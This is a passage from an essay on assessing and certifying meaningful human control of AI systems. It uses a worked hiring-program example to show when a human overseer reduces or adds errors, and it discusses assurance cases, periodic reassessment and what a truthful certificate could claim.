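In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded which errors they noticed and whether they overrode the right outputs. Researchers could also compare two designs, such as ones that give different kinds of explanation. Experiments provide much better evidence, but they take time and people trained in psychology or user studies. The results may not carry over to other settings, since someone supervising a car needs to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter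 may need training in moral reasoning. A software update or a change of staff might also require a new experiment. Some requirements have no agreed right answer to score against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That is sensible, though it would miss cases in which the checklist gives a clear but misleading result.

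### An overseer who adds mistakes

Suppose a hiring program has a trained overseer, a stop button and a complete log. It produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer reads them all conscientiously, catches 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct ones. Assume that every wrongful override causes an error. Then:

- she corrects 20 of the 50 errors, which leaves 30;
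- she overrides 5% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 47.5, or about 48.

The company ends up with about 78 errors per 1,000 outputs, compared with 50 without an overseer, even though every item on the checklist is still true.

If $e$ is the program's error rate, $c$ the share of errors the overseer catches and $w$ the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, oversight reduces the number of errors only when

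$$c\,e > w\,(1-e).$$

The reviewer catches 40% of the system's errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, she catches an error in 2% of cases and wrongly overrides a correct output in 4.75%. To do more good than harm at that override rate, she would have to catch more than 95% of the errors. If she still caught only 40%, she would have to keep wrongful overrides below about 2.1%.

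The same overseer would be useful with a worse program. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, she would correct 80 errors and introduce 40 new ones, leaving 160. So if the developers cut the program's error rate from 20% to 5%, her work would go from helpful to harmful without any item on the list changing.

The assumption about wrongful overrides matters because some of them might not cause errors. A colleague might reverse the override, or the two candidates might be equally good. If fewer than about 42% of wrongful overrides caused an error, the overseer would still reduce the total number of errors. Errors also differ in harm. Inviting an unsuitable candidate wastes an interview, while rejecting a suitable one may keep that person from getting a job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and it counts the risks that human intervention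 introduces.

A company could measure how well its overseer performs, but it would take days. To estimate her catch rate to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the company would need to observe her on roughly 92 wrong outputs. At a 5% error rate, this means reviewing about 1,840 outputs, which would take 31 hours at a minute each. The company could shorten the test by adding more wrong outputs, but an overseer who sees an error every other minute may pay closer attention than usual. A large employer could easily run this test, but a firm that hires three people a year could not. Even an excellent result would show only that she makes the decisions more accurate, not that anyone understands the rejections and answers for them.

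### Building an assurance case

An assurance case, which extends the safety case to other kinds of claim, can combine the checklist and the experiment. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the main claim is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while it operates within its defined scope. For the property of ability and authority, the hiring company could build a short assurance case as follows:

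1. *State the claim and its limits.* When the company screens applicants for sales jobs with the current version of the program, its recruiters can correct wrongful rejections before candidates hear the result.
2. *Break the claim into parts.* Recruiters see the rejected applications, have enough time to judge them, remove more mistakes than they add, and can reverse a rejection without asking permission.
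3. *Find evidence for each part.* Computer records show how long recruiters keep each file open. A trial shows how many mistakes they catch and add. The log shows whether past reversals took effect.
4. *Explain why the evidence supports the claim.* The trial used real applications at the normal pace, for example, so recruiters should perform about as well in their daily work.
5. *Record the doubts and try to settle them.*

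*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls these doubts "defeaters". The team and its reviewers gather evidence on each one. If the evidence refutes a doubt, they can set it aside. If the evidence sustains it, they must change the argument or the system, and may have to take a system that is already in use offline. The company's record might look like this:

| Doubt | Evidence | Result |
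|---|---|---|
| Recruiters may not open applications below the pass mark | They opened all 200 in a random sample | Refuted |
| Recruiters may add more mistakes than they remove | In a trial they caught 40% of errors and wrongly overrode 5% of correct outputs | Sustained, so a second recruiter must now agree to each override |
| Recruiters may take more care when they know it is a trial | None yet | Open |

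The company then has to repeat the trial. Suppose the recruiters now catch 36% of the errors and wrongly override only 1% of the correct outputs. Of the original 50 errors, 32 remain, and the recruiters add about 10, for a total of about 42. This part of the claim now holds, though not by much. Using a second recruiter also takes up time, so the team has to check again that recruiters have enough. The team would have saved effort by investigating the doubt about added mistakes first, because settling it changed the system that the other evidence described.

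The team would have given the same answers to a yes/no list before and after this change. The assurance case works better because the team has to justify expecting a trained recruiter with a stop button to reduce harm, and a reviewer can challenge that reasoning. But the Nimrod Review shows that people can treat this kind of document as a formality too. A reviewer who can't refuse approval has little reason to look for weaknesses in the argument.

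Other researchers have extended the method from safety to ethics. Christopher Burr and David Leslie, in *Ethical assurance* (2022), apply it to aims such as fairness and explainability, and want teams to build the argument while they design, develop and deploy a system. That would suit the explicit links in the fourth property, because people would record their reasons as they made each decision. Zoe Porter and colleagues, in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023), provide a reusable template for arguing that a particular use of a system is ethically acceptable. It covers benefits, harms, human autonomy and whether these are justly distributed, with transparency as a supporting principle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people can be in full control of a system and deliberately use it unethically. The template has room for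 this objection, which a case about control alone would leave out. Anyone using it must still judge how much harm to one group a benefit to another can justify, and defend that judgement.

### Checking again

An assurance case goes out of date when the system changes. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, deal with this in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* by repeating the assessment. Their "Socio-Technological Feedback Loop" has four nested loops, for governance, design, configuration and operation. Experience in the field can lead people to change the settings, redesign the system or reconsider the policy behind it.

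A team that includes lawyers, ethicists, military users, engineers and campaign groups first assesses how a system could cause unintended harm in a given setting. The team then defines the goals and values, and may choose a "harm model" that expresses them in a form the system can use. A set of rules may be enough for a ship's anti-missile gun, but a more complex situation may need a mathematical model. The team tests the system in many situations, for example by simulation, and decides whether it is under meaningful human control. If it is, the team may declare it "fit for initial deployment" for the specified mission, and then check it periodically. A new mission may require the team to repeat parts of this process.

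This declaration claims much less than a permanent certificate would. But Elands and colleagues say the method still needs a lot of research, and no institution yet decides whether a team represents everyone it should. Their example also shows a limit of reassessment. A commander is defending a compound against small armed drones while refugees approach on foot. When she loses the camera image showing where the refugees are, she switches the defence system to automatic, because it can still avoid shooting at drones above people. Then she learns that insurgents are gathering rocket artillery nearby. According to Elands and colleagues, a human must take over if the system's model does not cover the situation. But the commander gave up manual control because she could no longer see the refugees. A later review could add artillery to the model, but it would come too late to help her.

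Elands and colleagues do not say how often to repeat the check. If it were yearly, a harmful change at a random time would go unnoticed for six months on average. If the hiring company had kept its original overseer and its developers had cut the program's error rate from 20% to 5%, there would be 27.5 more errors per 1,000 outputs with her oversight than without it. At 10,000 outputs a month, that is 1,650 extra errors in six months. The company should therefore also reassess whenever it updates the program, replaces its overseers or increases their workload. Scheduled checks would still be useful for slower changes that nobody records, such as the clinician's gradual loss of independence.

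### What a certificate could truthfully say

Nobody can show that a system is fully under meaningful human control, so a truthful certificate has to make a weaker claim. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) discusses whether governments could strengthen their weapon reviews to evaluate the more modest "capacity for" such control. A reviewer can examine whether people would have the information, time and authority to control a weapon, without determining whether they will use them.

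A score would not solve the problem. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores a state's control over such weapons on five dimensions. Its illustrative weights are 30% for the ability to override the weapon, 25% each for the ability to understand it and to predict it, and 10% each for time to intervene and the ability to audit it later. If the score is a simple weighted average, a weapon that left nobody any time to intervene could still score 90%. The paper uses the framework only to locate the point at which compliance becomes impossible, and does not treat a high score as proof of compliance.

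For the hiring program, a truthful certificate might contain the following statements:

- It covers one version of the program, used by this company to screen applicants for sales jobs, with no more than 12 applications per recruiter per hour.
- On the date of the assessment, the assessors did not find any of the four properties completely missing.
- In a trial, two-person review reduced errors from 50 to about 42 per 1,000 outputs.
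- The assessors do not know whether recruiters work as carefully outside a trial, or whether rejected candidates would accept the company's definition of competence.
- A named manager understands the program's known faults and has accepted responsibility for its use.
- The certificate expires after six months, or earlier if the company changes the program, the recruiters or their workload.

A buyer could write these statements into a contract and demand compensation if they proved false. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until late 2027 only contracts are likely to settle whether the human fallback in a European system is real, and that certification therefore depends on how large a penalty the courts will enforce. A penalty gives the seller a reason to check the trial results before signing. Rejected candidates are not parties to the contract, so they would need their own right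 to see and challenge the certificate.
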